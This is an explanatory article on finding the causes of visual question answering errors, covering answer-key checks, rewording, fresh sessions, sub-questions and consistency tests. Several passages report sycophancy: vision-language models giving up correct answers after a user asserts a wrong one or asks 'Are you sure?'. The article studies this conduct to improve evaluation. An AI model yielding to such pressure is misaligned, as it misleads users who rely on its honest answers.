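# Finding the source of a visual question answering system's errors by asking it follow-up questions

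## Visual question answering systems and where their errors come from

A visual question answering (VQA) system takes an image and a question about it in ordinary language, such as "How many people are waiting in the queue?", and returns an answer, such as "5". The task took its present form in 2015, when researchers published a large collection of images with questions and human answers. Yearly competitions began in 2016. Nearly all VQA systems now use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text.

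A wrong answer from such a system reveals little about its cause. Suppose a system is shown a picture of a pig edited to have five legs, is asked "How many legs does this animal have?", and answers "four". The question comes from *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025), which built a set of altered pictures of familiar things, including 68 five-legged mammals. *See, Think, Use* (Ding, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, on an edited pig from that set, and the model got the count wrong. It may have failed to make out the fifth leg, or it may have registered all five and still given the number that pigs usually have. The output would be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, one can ask the system being diagnosed (the target system) follow-up questions about the one it got wrong (the main question).

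### Early models and language priors

Researchers began looking for the habits behind wrong answers soon after the task was introduced. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016) examined three models that scored between 54% and 60% on the standard validation questions. The simplest had two channels, one turning the image into a list of numbers and the other doing the same for the question. A final layer combined the two and picked from a fixed list of answers.

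Agrawal and colleagues first checked whether the models made errors on test items that were unlike the training data. They measured the distance from each test item to its nearest neighbours in the training set, and for two of the three models accuracy dropped as the distance grew (a correlation of about −0.4). The simplest model, for example, got the colour of a green cone wrong after training on data that included cones and the colour green but no green cones. Next they gave the models only the first half of each question's words. The simplest model gave the same answer as it did to the full question 40% of the time, and the other two did so 49% and 45% of the time. They then asked the same question about different images. For 56% of 263 frequently asked questions, the simplest model gave the same answer on at least half of the images.

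It is easy to read too much into that last figure. People wrote the questions while looking at the pictures, so they asked "What covers the ground?" only when snow covered it, and a model that always answered "snow" was always right. Agrawal and colleagues concede that this behaviour is in a sense "correct", because training rewards a model for matching the statistics of its data.

A language prior is an answer that a system favours because of the question's wording or a familiar scene, regardless of what the image shows. Early models tended to answer "2" to "how many" questions and "white" to "what color" questions. Ordinary test sets hid this problem because their answers followed the same distribution as the training answers. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) therefore regrouped existing questions so that, for every type of question, the common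 answers in the test differed from those in training. For "what sport" questions, the most common answer was "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The accuracy of the 2016 competition winner fell from 61% to 34%, and that of a model that never received the image fell from 48% to 20%. A drop of this size is good evidence that a model relies on priors in general, but it doesn't show whether any particular wrong answer came from one.

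### How a current system is built

A current VLM has three main parts. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises the patch. A connector converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the converted vectors, the question and the tokens already written. *Seeing Clearly, Reasoning Confidently* (2026) writes the patch vectors of an image X as U = E(X), the connector's output as V = C(U) and the embedded question as T. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes this arrangement in Qwen2.5-VL, a family of open models, where the patch vectors enter the language model's context just as word vectors do. Most of the inference happens in the language model, which *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026),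 an introduction to the field, calls the main "reasoning engine".

In many VLMs, the language prior has a new origin because the language model has already trained on vast amounts of text before developers attach a vision encoder. Vo, Dang and colleagues suspect that it carries over strong expectations from that text, which, for example, rarely mentions a pig with a fifth leg. The picture can also trigger the prior. Ding and colleagues found that their models rarely gave the familiar count when given only the question, but gave it for most of the edited images. This makes sense because the question says "this animal", so only the image identifies it as a pig.

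Some products add further stages. Reasoning models generate a long intermediate text before the answer, and OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) introduced two models, o3 and o4-mini, that crop, zoom and rotate the picture while reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash manipulates the picture by writing and running Python code. In an example from Doshi's *Introducing Agentic Vision in Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), it counts the digits on a hand by drawing a numbered box on each, and the marked picture goes back into its context before it answers. Doshi reports a gain of 5–10% on most vision benchmarks. These tools also add steps where an error can arise. A system may crop the wrong region, or crop the right one and fail to use it in the answer. *See2Think* (2026), a study of GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B, found that the models generally chose relevant operations but had more trouble carrying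 them out and using the resulting pictures.

The models of 2016 could only pick an answer from a list. Current systems write free text, accept several images at once, and can describe a picture or draw boxes around the objects in it. These abilities make it practical to diagnose errors by asking follow-up questions. Current systems also score far higher on ordinary pictures, but a system with high scores can still answer from what is typical instead of from the picture. When Vo, Dang and colleagues tested five leading models of 2025, the models answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly but got only about 2% of the leg counts right on edited animals.

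### What black-box access shows

Black-box access means being able to send a system inputs and read its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) contrasts it with white-box access, which adds the model's weights (its learned numbers), its internal activations and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access falls between the two, and includes even seeing the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words. Studies can easily go beyond black-box access. Ding and colleagues, for example, describe a method for any interface that accepts images and text, but when a direct reply named none of the permitted options, they used next-word probabilities to decide which option to score.

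Someone with black-box access can repeat the question about the pig, reword it, or swap the picture, and compare the replies. They cannot study the encoder and the language model separately, and they may not even know which picture reached the encoder. According to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, the "low" detail setting shrinks an image to fit within 512 by 512 pixels. This reduces a square photograph 2,048 pixels wide to a quarter of its width, so a leg 40 pixels across becomes 10 pixels across. Users cannot read the intermediate reasoning either. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* documentation, they can get a summary of it and a count of the tokens, but not the text.

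Still, black-box tests have the advantage of running on the system people use. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for this reason that auditors should have at least this much access. Casper and colleagues argue that it is too little, partly because the evaluator's choice of queries biases the findings. Both points apply to investigating a single wrong answer, since follow-up questions test the real system but can reveal only what somebody thought to ask about.

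### Possible sources of the error

At least seven things can lie behind a wrong answer, and each calls for a different repair.

| Source | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty question or reference answer | The fifth "leg" is really the tail, so "four" was right | Correct the answer key or reword the question |
| Evidence missing from the image | The edge of the picture cuts off the fifth leg | Get a better picture |
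| Perception error | Two legs stand close together and the system takes them for one | Send more pixels or a crop; in the long run, improve the encoder |
| Knowledge error | Asked where this breed comes from, the system recognises the breed and names the wrong country | Supply the fact, or name the breed in the question |
| Reasoning error | The system lists two front legs and three hind legs and adds them up to four | Have it work step by step, or calculate with code |
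| Unused perception | The system draws boxes around five legs and answers "four" | Have it locate the legs first and answer from the boxes |
| Answer format | The system replies "four, plus one extra" and the scoring program keeps the first number | Change the answer instructions or the scoring program |

Bad answer keys and format problems can account for a fair share of the errors. In *Error Analysis for Visual Question Answering*, Podtikhov, Shaban and colleagues (2021) sorted 1,000 errors by hand. For the model that had won the 2019 competition, 8.4% were sound answers that matched none of the ten human ones, such as "safety" instead of "prevent fire" as the reason for a fire extinguisher in a kitchen. Another 9.4% had the wrong form ("bag" for "bags"), and 4.8% were of the wrong type ("yes" to "What has two blue doors?"). These proportions may not hold for current systems, which do not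 choose from a fixed list. For the same model, 49.2% of the errors fitted no category except "wrong answer", so reading the outputs left about half of the errors unexplained.

The question about the pig's legs needs no outside fact, so a knowledge error is unlikely there. In *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026) study questions that do need one. In one of their examples, the model recognised a pale tussock moth, a species native to Asia and Europe, but said it lived on the East Coast of North America. To classify such failures, they ask the question again and name the thing in the picture. If the model now answers correctly, they call the fact "unrecallable", because the model could produce it but not starting from the image. If the model fails again, they call the fact "unknown". Rewording the question can help the model produce an unrecallable fact,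 but an unknown fact has to be supplied from outside.

Final scores don't reveal unused perception, in which a model sees the relevant details but doesn't use them in its answer. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is not Enough*, asked models questions such as "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars in them. When prompted to describe the scene first, a model may list every car with its colour and then, in the same reply, answer for only one. The question is also faulty because it has no single answer, so the case falls under two of the headings above. Marking the candidates in the picture, which should help if the problem is perception, barely helped four of the five models. With the marks alone, GPT-5.4-mini gave a suitable response, listing the options or asking which one was meant, in 0.7% of cases. This rose to 88.8% when it was also instructed to inspect the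 candidates, judge whether only one fits and then decide. Gemini-3.1-Pro was the exception, as its rate of suitable responses rose from 3% to 76% with the marks alone, so the same wrong answer can need different fixes in different systems.

Ding and colleagues measured how much accuracy depends on choosing the right remedy. On questions about small objects in large photographs, a finer image raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 59.2% to 82.7%, while step-by-step reasoning left it at 58.1%. On geometry problems, reasoning raised accuracy from 54.1% to 72.5%, while a finer image added about two points. Neither remedy alone raised accuracy on the edited pictures above 10%. The researchers also used their diagnostic tests to choose a remedy for each question. When they deliberately swapped the remedies, accuracy on the geometry problems fell from 72% to 56%. However, the tests relied on the answer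 key, which someone diagnosing a new error may not have.

### Operational labels and causes

A phrase like "perception error" can be an operational label or a causal explanation. An operational label only summarizes the results of stated tests, which anyone can rerun. For example, Ding and colleagues call a wrong leg count a "see error" when the model, told to draw a box around every leg, draws the wrong number of boxes. They call it "seen but not used" when the number of boxes is right and the model also answers correctly from a written description of the picture. A causal explanation is the stronger claim that a particular process inside the system produced the wrong count, and that the answer would have been different without it. Internal probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from a model's internal states, can provide evidence about this stronger claim, but they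 require more than black-box access.

An error's label depends on the tests used to assign it. On some datasets, Ding and colleagues assumed the model would pass the written-description test instead of running it, so a reasoning error there would count as unused perception. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that their own labels "should not be interpreted as causal ground truth". They point out that a model may pass their check for recognising an insect but represent the insect too coarsely to answer the factual question that follows.

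*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) labels each error in its main categories by its "most proximal cause", defined as the failure that, if corrected alone, would make the answer right. This is a causal claim, and testing it would require making the correction and running the system again, but the paper relies on the judgment of another model, GPT-4o. The definition also assumes that each error has exactly one such failure. Suppose that a sharper picture would change the answer about the pig from "four" to "five", and that an instruction to box the legs first would do the same. The definition then gives no reason to prefer one correction over the other. Or suppose that the encoder blurs the fifth leg, and that the language model would have answered "four" even if the leg had been sharp. Then no single correction works, so the error has no most proximal cause, even though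 both the encoder and the language model are at fault.

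## Confirming the error and asking questions that do not influence one another

An apparent error is worth investigating only if the answer is really wrong and the system gives it reliably. Both need checking before any question about the cause. The follow-up questions must not influence one another, because a reply that merely repeats an earlier one adds little evidence.

### Checking the answer key

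The answer key can be wrong even in a widely used benchmark such as POPE, which tests whether VLMs report objects that are absent from a picture. POPE asks questions such as "Is there a motorcycle in the image?" about 500 photographs and takes its official answers from the labels of an older photo collection, MSCOCO. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people look at the pictures again and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for each question. Of the official "yes" answers, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous. The old labels counted a scooter as a motorcycle and parsley on a plate as broccoli. The "no" answers were better, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous, mostly because the first annotators had overlooked something small, such as a person behind glass.

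So when a model answers "no" and the key has "yes", the key may be wrong. Ovis2-8B missed 210 of 1,500 objects under the old key, but about 64 of 1,180 under the new one. The corrections also exposed errors that the old key had hidden. On the easiest set of absent objects, the model's false alarms rose from 22 to 45.

Correcting the labels can drastically shorten a list of errors. *SpecLook* (2026), which studies when a VLM can safely answer from a single view of a picture, counted 234 such answers on POPE as wrong. The new labels made 137 of them correct and removed 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors. The method had judged all 234 answers reliable, so bad labels are probably more common among them than among errors in general. Still, anyone trying to explain all 234 would have spent most of their effort on mistakes in the answer key.

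Checking a single error takes little work. Two people who have not seen the system's answer look at the picture and answer the question, with "can't tell" as an option. If they disagree, the question probably needs rewording. For example, "Is there a bear in the image?" has no clear answer when the picture shows a teddy bear.

### Repeating and rewording the main question

VLMs usually choose each token partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. Repeating the main question, each time in a new conversation, shows how often the wrong answer comes up. A few identical answers are weak evidence that the system always gives that answer. If it gives some other answer a fraction m of the time, the chance that n repetitions all miss it is (1 − m)ⁿ. With five repetitions, this chance stays above 5% until m reaches about 45%. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*,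 drew 21 answers per question to find questions on which a model is settled. With 21 repetitions, the chance still stays above 5% until m reaches about 13%.

The next step is to reword the question without changing its meaning. In *Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2019), Shah, Chen and colleagues collected three human rephrasings for each of 40,504 questions. In one example, a leading model of the time gave four different answers (banana, remote, paper and pizza) to four ways of asking what was in a basket. Shah and colleagues scored each model by the share of question groups in which it answered all k wordings correctly. Pythia, a version of the model that won the 2018 competition, scored 63.4% for one wording and 39.5% for all four. To improve consistency, they trained the model to also generate a question from its own answer and then answer that question correctly,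 a method called cycle consistency. This raised Pythia's score on all four wordings to 44.3%.

*Consistency and Uncertainty* (Khan and Fu, 2024) uses rephrasing to test black-box systems. A small second model receives the picture and the target system's answer, and writes a question to which that answer would be correct. The target system then answers the new question. After up to five rounds, the share of replies that match the original answer serves as a measure of reliability. On OK-VQA, a set of questions that need outside knowledge, BLIP could answer 25% of all questions before its error rate passed 20%. Among the questions on which all five rounds agreed, it could answer 44% within the same limit.

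The method did much less for questions that people had written to fool VQA models. On these questions, at an error rate of 40%, BLIP could answer 51% of all questions and 53% of those with full agreement. One likely reason is that some errors persist when the question is reworded, such as answering "four" because pigs have four legs. Some of the generated questions also strayed from the original. For a surfing picture and the answer "1", they included "how many people are in the picture?" but also "what is white on the ground?". Khan and Fu tested small models by today's standards, the largest with 11 billion parameters.

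Larger and newer models still react to wording, though to very different degrees. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) asked about an object's colour in eight different wordings. The three main models gave the same answer to all eight in 81.7% of cases on average. A larger model, InternVL-26B, followed the picture 55–57% of the time when the question began with "Can you tell me" or "Describe", and more than 76% of the time with the other wordings. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical images that kept randomness to a minimum, found that how often rewording changed the answer varied elevenfold between models.

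This instability does not show up in average accuracy. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), rewording had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems that answer questions about tissue slides, but 8–23% of the individual answers changed. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, saw the same pattern in 13 text-only models. They also found that at least one wording often produced the right answer, and took this as a sign that the models have the knowledge but retrieve it unreliably. This inference is weaker when there are few possible answers, because guessing at random on five wordings of a yes/no question gives at least one right answer 31 times out of 32.

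Repeating and rewording the question sorts errors into three groups. If the answer varies under identical wording, the error is at least partly sampling noise. If the answer is steady for each wording but differs between wordings, the system is sensitive to wording, and the first step is to find the phrase that changes the answer. If the same wrong answer comes back every time, the error is stable and the search for its source can begin. The image file should stay the same throughout. In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) showed models pictures of written questions and found that resolution and text colour affected accuracy even when the models could read the text.

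### Why follow-up questions belong in fresh sessions

A fresh session contains only the picture and one question. In a continuing conversation, the system receives the whole transcript each time, so its earlier answer becomes part of the input for the next one. This can distort the next reply, because the system may stick to its earlier answer or abandon it because the new question sounds like a challenge.

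Huang and Zhang measured the first tendency in text-only models. They took moral questions on which a model's answers varied, put the less usual answer into the transcript and asked again. The models switched back only 53% as often as they would have if the second answer had been independent of the first. When the earlier turn also contained a justification, the figure fell to 37–40%. Follow-up answers in the same conversation are therefore poor evidence about an error if the system explained its first answer at length.

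In VLMs, early errors can also grow. For *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built 4,992 six-turn dialogues about pictures and introduced a false claim at the third turn. Accuracy collapsed from the third turn to the fifth and recovered markedly at the sixth, when the user asked the model to look closely at the image again. The recovery suggests that the visual information was still available but the text had outweighed it. A wrong answer late in such a dialogue would look like a perception error to anyone who didn't know about the earlier turns.

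In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) studied how VLMs give in to users' wrong answers. They took questions that five reasoning models had answered correctly and had a user assert a wrong answer, either with the question or in a second turn, after the model had answered. The figures are the average shares of cases in which the model adopted the wrong answer.

| Model | Assertion comes with the question | Assertion comes after the model's answer |
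|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 51% |
| Grok 4.2 | 37% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% | 24% |

When shown their own answers, Grok 4.2 kept its answer far more often, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned its answer more often. The direction of this effect depends on the model, so one can't correct for it and it is better to avoid it. Even mild pressure can be effective. When the assertion came with the question, simply stating the wrong answer succeeded 58% of the time on average, compared with 45% for an appeal to authority.

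Asking "Are you sure?" can influence a model's answer even though the question doesn't suggest a different one. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which this challenge alone changed 46% of answers, averaged over ten models and seven tasks. A model may change its answer because it has corrected a mistake or because it has given in to the challenge. When Huang and Zhang disputed answers to arithmetic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation and mostly ended up with the right result. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually switched without showing its work, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it was more likely to abandon correct answers than wrong ones.

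Telling the system the correct answer is no better as a test. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) collected 81 factual errors that a small text-only model had repeated when asked a second time. Asking further times corrected two of them and a fresh chat corrected none, but stating the right answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the phrasing. In related tests the model mostly copied the answer word for word, so its agreement is little evidence of whether it could have found the answer itself. Tran's result also shows that a fresh session does not correct a stable error, although it does keep earlier text out of the test. Replies from separate sessions are not independent evidence either, because the same model weights produce them all.

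The wording of a follow-up question can also suggest an answer. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, showed models strange pictures together with a false sentence describing the ordinary version of the scene. GPT-5.1 answered 7.9% of the questions correctly, against 26.3% without any added text. It reached 84.2% when it first described the picture without seeing the sentence and then weighed its description against the sentence in a separate call. Part of this gain came from the two-step procedure itself, since GPT-5.1 still reached 63.7% when the sentence was visible from the start. Under the same procedure, withholding the sentence from the first step raised the accuracy of four other models by between 3 and 9 points and lowered that of one, Kimi-K2.5, by about 5. It is safest to leave one's suspicion out of the question and ask "How many legs does this animal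 have?" instead of "Did you miss the fifth leg?".

### When to continue the conversation

Some questions depend on the earlier conversation. If the error occurred in the tenth turn, a fresh session may not reproduce it, because the nine earlier turns may have contributed to it. Tests of whether a system contradicts its earlier claims also need the earlier conversation, as do lie detectors that ask follow-up questions after a suspect statement. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an automated examiner played a user with a goal, such as finding a parking space, and interviewed VLMs about a picture. By one measure, the rate of false statements about the picture was 5–23 percentage points higher than with simpler methods, such as asking for a caption. Questions asked in separate sessions would probably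 miss some of these errors.

Replaying the transcript up to a chosen point and changing one thing isolates the effect of that change in such a test. Huang and Zhang ran every conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once with that line deleted, and subtracted the rate of changed answers without the objection from the rate with it. They needed the subtraction because some models change their answers even when nobody objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on the harder arithmetic problems.

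### Wording a question whose answer can be trusted

Yes/no questions are easy to score, but their answers are easier to guess than those to open questions. The format also affects how well the system answers. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo et al., 2026) took open questions that VLMs had answered correctly and turned them into yes/no and multiple-choice questions with the same content. On a general test set, all three models compared lost more than 15% of their correct answers. The losses were largest on counting and spatial relations. A system that fails "Are there five legs?" may therefore still be able to count them, so an open question is the better first choice when the answer is a number or a single word.

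When a follow-up question has to be yes/no, a model that favors one answer can seem to know more than it does. In Neuhaus and Hein's results, under the corrected labels, InternVL2.5-26B-MPO missed only 0.2% of the objects that were present, but also answered "yes" for about 21% of the absent ones. A "no" from this model is therefore strong evidence, much stronger than a "yes". Other models lean slightly toward "no". PaliGemma2-10B, for example, answered "yes" to 40% of the questions, although "yes" was correct for 43%.

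Asking the question both ways exposes such a preference. A consistent system answers "yes" to exactly one of "Does the animal have more than four legs?" and "Does the animal have four legs or fewer?". Huang and Zhang calculate the bias by adding the shares of "yes" replies to the two opposite versions and subtracting 1. If the shares are 90% and 40%, the bias is 0.3. In their text-only models, the bias was at most 6.6 points on moral questions when nobody objected, but it shifted towards "no" by up to 26 points under pressure. This shift is another reason to use fresh sessions.

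Distractors, or false alternatives, help detect a system that says "yes" to everything, but they have to be plausible. With POPE's original labels, InternVL2.5-8B wrongly reported 3% of absent objects chosen at random, but 23% of those that often appear alongside the things in the picture. For a kitchen scene without a kettle, "Is there a kettle?" is therefore a much better test of whether the system is using the image than "Is there a giraffe?"

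Even a well-balanced test leaves room for luck. Suppose that a system really knows the answer to a share k of comparable questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance g of guessing right. The share of correct answers is then p = k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives

k = (p − g)/(1 − g).

For yes/no questions, g = 0.5, so a system that gets 80% right has k = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. It answers 60% of the questions without guessing and guesses on the other 40%, getting half of those right. The formula applies to the set of questions as a whole, so it can't identify which correct answers were lucky guesses.

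A stricter test asks about one true item and three distractors in separate sessions, and counts a pass only if all four replies are right. Someone who flips a coin for each reply passes with probability (1/2)⁴, or one time in sixteen. If a system passes 80% of such tests, k is about 0.79. Separate sessions are essential because a system that sees all four items together and knows that exactly one is true can pass one time in four by picking at random, and the same 80% then gives a k of only 0.73.

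The figure of one in sixteen assumes that a guesser answers "yes" half the time. A guesser that always answers "yes" never passes, while one that answers "yes" a quarter of the time passes with probability 0.25 × 0.75³, or slightly more than one time in ten. This is the highest pass rate that blind guessing can reach if the probability of "yes" is constant. The correction also assumes that a system without the knowledge guesses at random, which is false if the system has a language prior. If a system has to choose between "four" and "five" for a set of five-legged animals and is right only 10% of the time, the formula gives k = −0.8. Since k is the share of knowledge, it can't be negative, so the replies can't be random guesses and something is biasing the system towards "four".

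## Asking about the parts of the question

Once a wrong answer proves stable, the next step is to ask sub-questions, each about one fact that the main question depends on. For example, whether a banana is ripe enough to eat depends on its colour. If a system wrongly answers "no" when asked whether a yellow banana is ripe enough, one can ask it in a fresh session what colour the banana is. The reply "green" points to a perception error, while "yellow" suggests that the system took in the colour and went wrong afterwards.

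The method needs only black-box access and works on any system that answers questions. The replies are hard to interpret, though, because a correct sub-answer can be a lucky guess and the system may not use the same information to answer the main question.

### Where sub-questions come from

Crowd workers wrote the largest early collection of sub-questions, for *SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020). The researchers divided the questions in a standard VQA dataset into perception questions, which need only what is visible, such as objects, colours, positions and counts, and reasoning questions, which also need knowledge or logic, like "Is this a home or a hotel?". For each reasoning question, the workers wrote the perception questions that someone would need to answer to settle it. For example, "Is the airplane taking off or landing?" led to "Are the wheels out?".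 Of 463 workers who passed a first test, the researchers kept the 91 who wrote good sub-questions. The validation set has 15,448 reasoning questions with 52,573 sub-questions.

Selvaraju and colleagues also checked whether the sub-questions were sufficient. Workers saw the sub-questions and their answers but not the picture, and in 89.3% of cases most of them got the main question right. With neither picture nor sub-questions, the figure was 52%. If 52% is the guess rate, the sub-questions settled about 78% of the main questions. Nobody checked whether each sub-question was necessary, since a worker would have to think of every possible way to answer the main question.

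Templates take fewer resources, and their answers are exact if a full description of the picture exists. *ChartProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026) generates questions about charts from the code that drew them. Its perception questions ask, for example, how many bars there are. Grounding questions link names to bars ("What is the value for Spain?" would be one), and simple reasoning questions ask for a single sum, difference or ranking. On bar charts, InternVL-3.5-8B was weakest at perception (36.8%, against 52.1% for grounding and 53.5% for simple reasoning), while Qwen3.5-9B was poor at both perception (15.2%) and simple reasoning (12.6%).

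Khoshnoodi and Bargal designed each question so that a wrong answer would be attributable to one skill, but their training experiment casts doubt on this. After they trained InternVL only on perception questions about bar charts, its accuracy on simple reasoning questions about CLEVR, a set of computer-drawn scenes of simple solids, rose from 13.6% to 80.1%. Part of the gain may come from learning the answer format that the scoring program expects. But a model must read two quantities before it can add them, so a wrong answer to a "reasoning" sub-question may well be a perception error.

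Ordinary photographs have no such code, so the most convenient way to get sub-questions is to have a language model write them. But the model may fail to break the question up. The model in *Self-Questioning Vision-Language Models* (2026) learned to write its own sub-questions, and for "What sport is being played?" it sometimes asked "What game is this?". A reply to that question only repeats the original error and appears to confirm it. A language model's reference answers can also be wrong. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), Singla, Garg and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write questions and answers for 540 pictures. Human reviewers corrected 11.7% of the answers when the model had built its questions from perceptual sub-questions, and 42.8% when it had written harder questions from the picture alone. It is therefore safer to have a person answer each sub-question before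 putting it to the target system.

One could also train a model to write the most informative sub-questions. In 2022, Uehara, Duan and Harada, in *Learning to Ask Informative Sub-Questions for Visual Question Answering*, did this with an "info-score". Let L be the target system's loss, a penalty that grows as its answer moves away from the correct one. The info-score of a sub-question is then

info-score = L(main question) − L(main question, sub-question and sub-answer).

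Generated sub-questions with their answers raised the target system's accuracy from 69.7% to 77.1%, and human-written ones raised it to 81.9%. Without answers, the generated sub-questions raised it to only 70.2%, so nearly all of the gain came from the answers. Those answers came from a second model that had seen the correct answer to the main question. In one example, the main question was which side of the plate the fork was on, the sub-question was "is the fork on the left?" and the reply was "yes". Such a sub-question helps the target system and gets a high info-score, but it is useless for diagnosis because the sub-question and its answer already contain the main answer.

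### Questions that follow from an answer

An evaluator can write the next question from the system's previous answer. If the system answers "three" to "How many birds?", it should answer "yes" to "Are there three birds?". Entailed questions like this need no answer key, because the first answer determines what the second should be.

Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh (2019), in *Are Red Roses Red?*, wrote rules that derive three types of follow-up question from a question and its answer. If the answer to "What room is this?" is "bathroom", then "Is this a bathroom?" (yes) is an equivalent question, "Is there a bathroom in the picture?" (yes) asks about a necessary condition, and "Is this a kitchen?" (no) asks about a mutually exclusive alternative. To test the rules, they showed crowd workers the original question and answer without the picture. The workers answered 99% of the derived questions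 and got 97% of those right. They attempted only 13% of unrelated questions about the same pictures.

Ribeiro and colleagues then asked three models questions derived from ones the models had answered correctly. On average, the models gave the implied answer 72.5–75.0% of the time. They did well on necessary conditions (87–92%) and badly on mutually exclusive alternatives (42–50%), where a coin flip would score 50%. In the examples above, only the mutually exclusive question has the answer "no", so a tendency to say "yes" could produce much of this pattern.

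The models did worst when the derived question raised the count by one. After correctly counting one bird, they should have said "no" to "Are there 2 birds?", but they gave the implied answer to only 22–35% of such questions. A model with a special counting module scored lowest. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect that the models never learned to handle numbers in questions because 12.3% of the answers in the training data contained a number, but only 0.3% of the questions did. So when two answers conflict, the original answer may be fine, and the system may have mishandled the follow-up question.

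A stricter test is whether a model correctly answers every question in a set about one fact. Ray, Sikka and colleagues (2019), in *Sunny and Dark Outside?!*, generated such sets from labelled objects in photographs ("is the cup white?", "is the cup black?", "what color is cup?"). They also had people write sets that need common sense, for example that a vegetarian pizza has no pepperoni on it. A strong model of the time answered 71.4% of the questions in an average generated set correctly, but got every question right in only 36.3% of the sets. For the human-written sets, the figures were 59.6% and 26.1%. Extra training on both kinds raised the share of perfect generated sets to 54.7%, but the share of perfect human-written sets fell slightly to 24.7%, so the model had probably learned the templates of the generated questions.

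Ray and colleagues call a set of answers "perfectly consistent" only if the answers are correct as well as compatible. In one of their examples, the model called a small child large, denied that the child was small and confirmed that the child was large. These three answers are compatible but wrong. Anyone investigating an error needs to distinguish compatibility from correctness. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) does so with pairs of opposite questions about classic visual illusions. GPT-5 gave compatible answers to 92.3% of the pairs, but both answers were right for only 61.2%. For the other 31.1%, its answers were compatible but wrong. If a system answers "four" about the five-legged pig and then agrees that the pig has four legs, the second answer shows only that the error is stable.

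Conflicting answers are more useful because they prove that at least one answer is wrong, even when nobody knows the correct one. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing, which means checking that related inputs produce suitably related outputs. For instance, one can test a program that calculates sines by checking that sin(x) equals sin(π − x), without knowing either value. Yuan, Wang and colleagues applied this to ten VQA models in *Perception Matters* (2021). They asked for the number of people and giraffes together, then for each separately, and checked the sum. For one picture, a model counted four fences and sheep in total, but two fences and three sheep when asked about each separately.

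Yuan and colleagues found more than 4.9 million violations across all their relations. The winner of the 2020 competition broke the sum rule in 95.0% of 142,213 cases. Three other models broke it in only 24–35% of cases, but this was because they answered "0" to most counting questions, and 0 = 0 + 0 satisfies the rule. When the researchers covered one of the counted objects with a white patch, the count should have dropped by one, but these three models failed this test more than 99% of the time. A good consistency score therefore means little until one has checked that the model isn't just repeating the same answer.

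Yuan and colleagues call the violations perception failures, which is too strong. Changing "people and giraffes" to "giraffes and people" altered the competition winner's answer in 24.1% of cases, although there was nothing new to perceive.

Current VLMs still give contradictory answers of this kind. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) presents BedBench, a set of questions about objects that are built from 10–15 blocks and shown from two sides. Models counted the blocks of each colour and, in a separate question, named the most common colours. For twelve open models without step-by-step reasoning, the named colours matched the models' own counts on 21.6% of objects. For four leading commercial models with reasoning, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 39.0%.

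### Four combinations of answers

When the true answers to a main question and a sub-question are both known, there are four possible results, because the system can get each question right or wrong. The table shows what each result suggests, with invented counts for 100 items.

| Main answer | Sub-answer | Items | Natural reading | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 62 | The system used the fact | It reached the main answer another way, or guessed |
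| Right | Wrong | 14 | A language prior or luck produced the main answer | It relied on a different visible fact, or misread the sub-question |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | Perception was intact and something later failed | The sub-answer was a guess, or the system missed another fact that it needed |
| Wrong | Wrong | 9 | A perception error caused the wrong answer | The system would have failed even with the right fact |

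Selvaraju and colleagues discuss the same four cases. A model can correctly classify a banana as ripe from its black spots while getting the colour question wrong. It may also have detected the colour but failed to connect it with the word "yellow". When only the sub-answer is right, however, they call the error "a clear reasoning failure", because people could answer the main question from the sub-questions. That conclusion is too strong, since people had the answers to all the sub-questions for a picture, while a single correct reply shows at most that the system has one of the facts. Their term "reasoning" also includes background knowledge. A system that detects yellow but lacks the knowledge that yellow bananas are ripe has made a knowledge error, while one that has both but doesn't use the colour is a case of unused perception.

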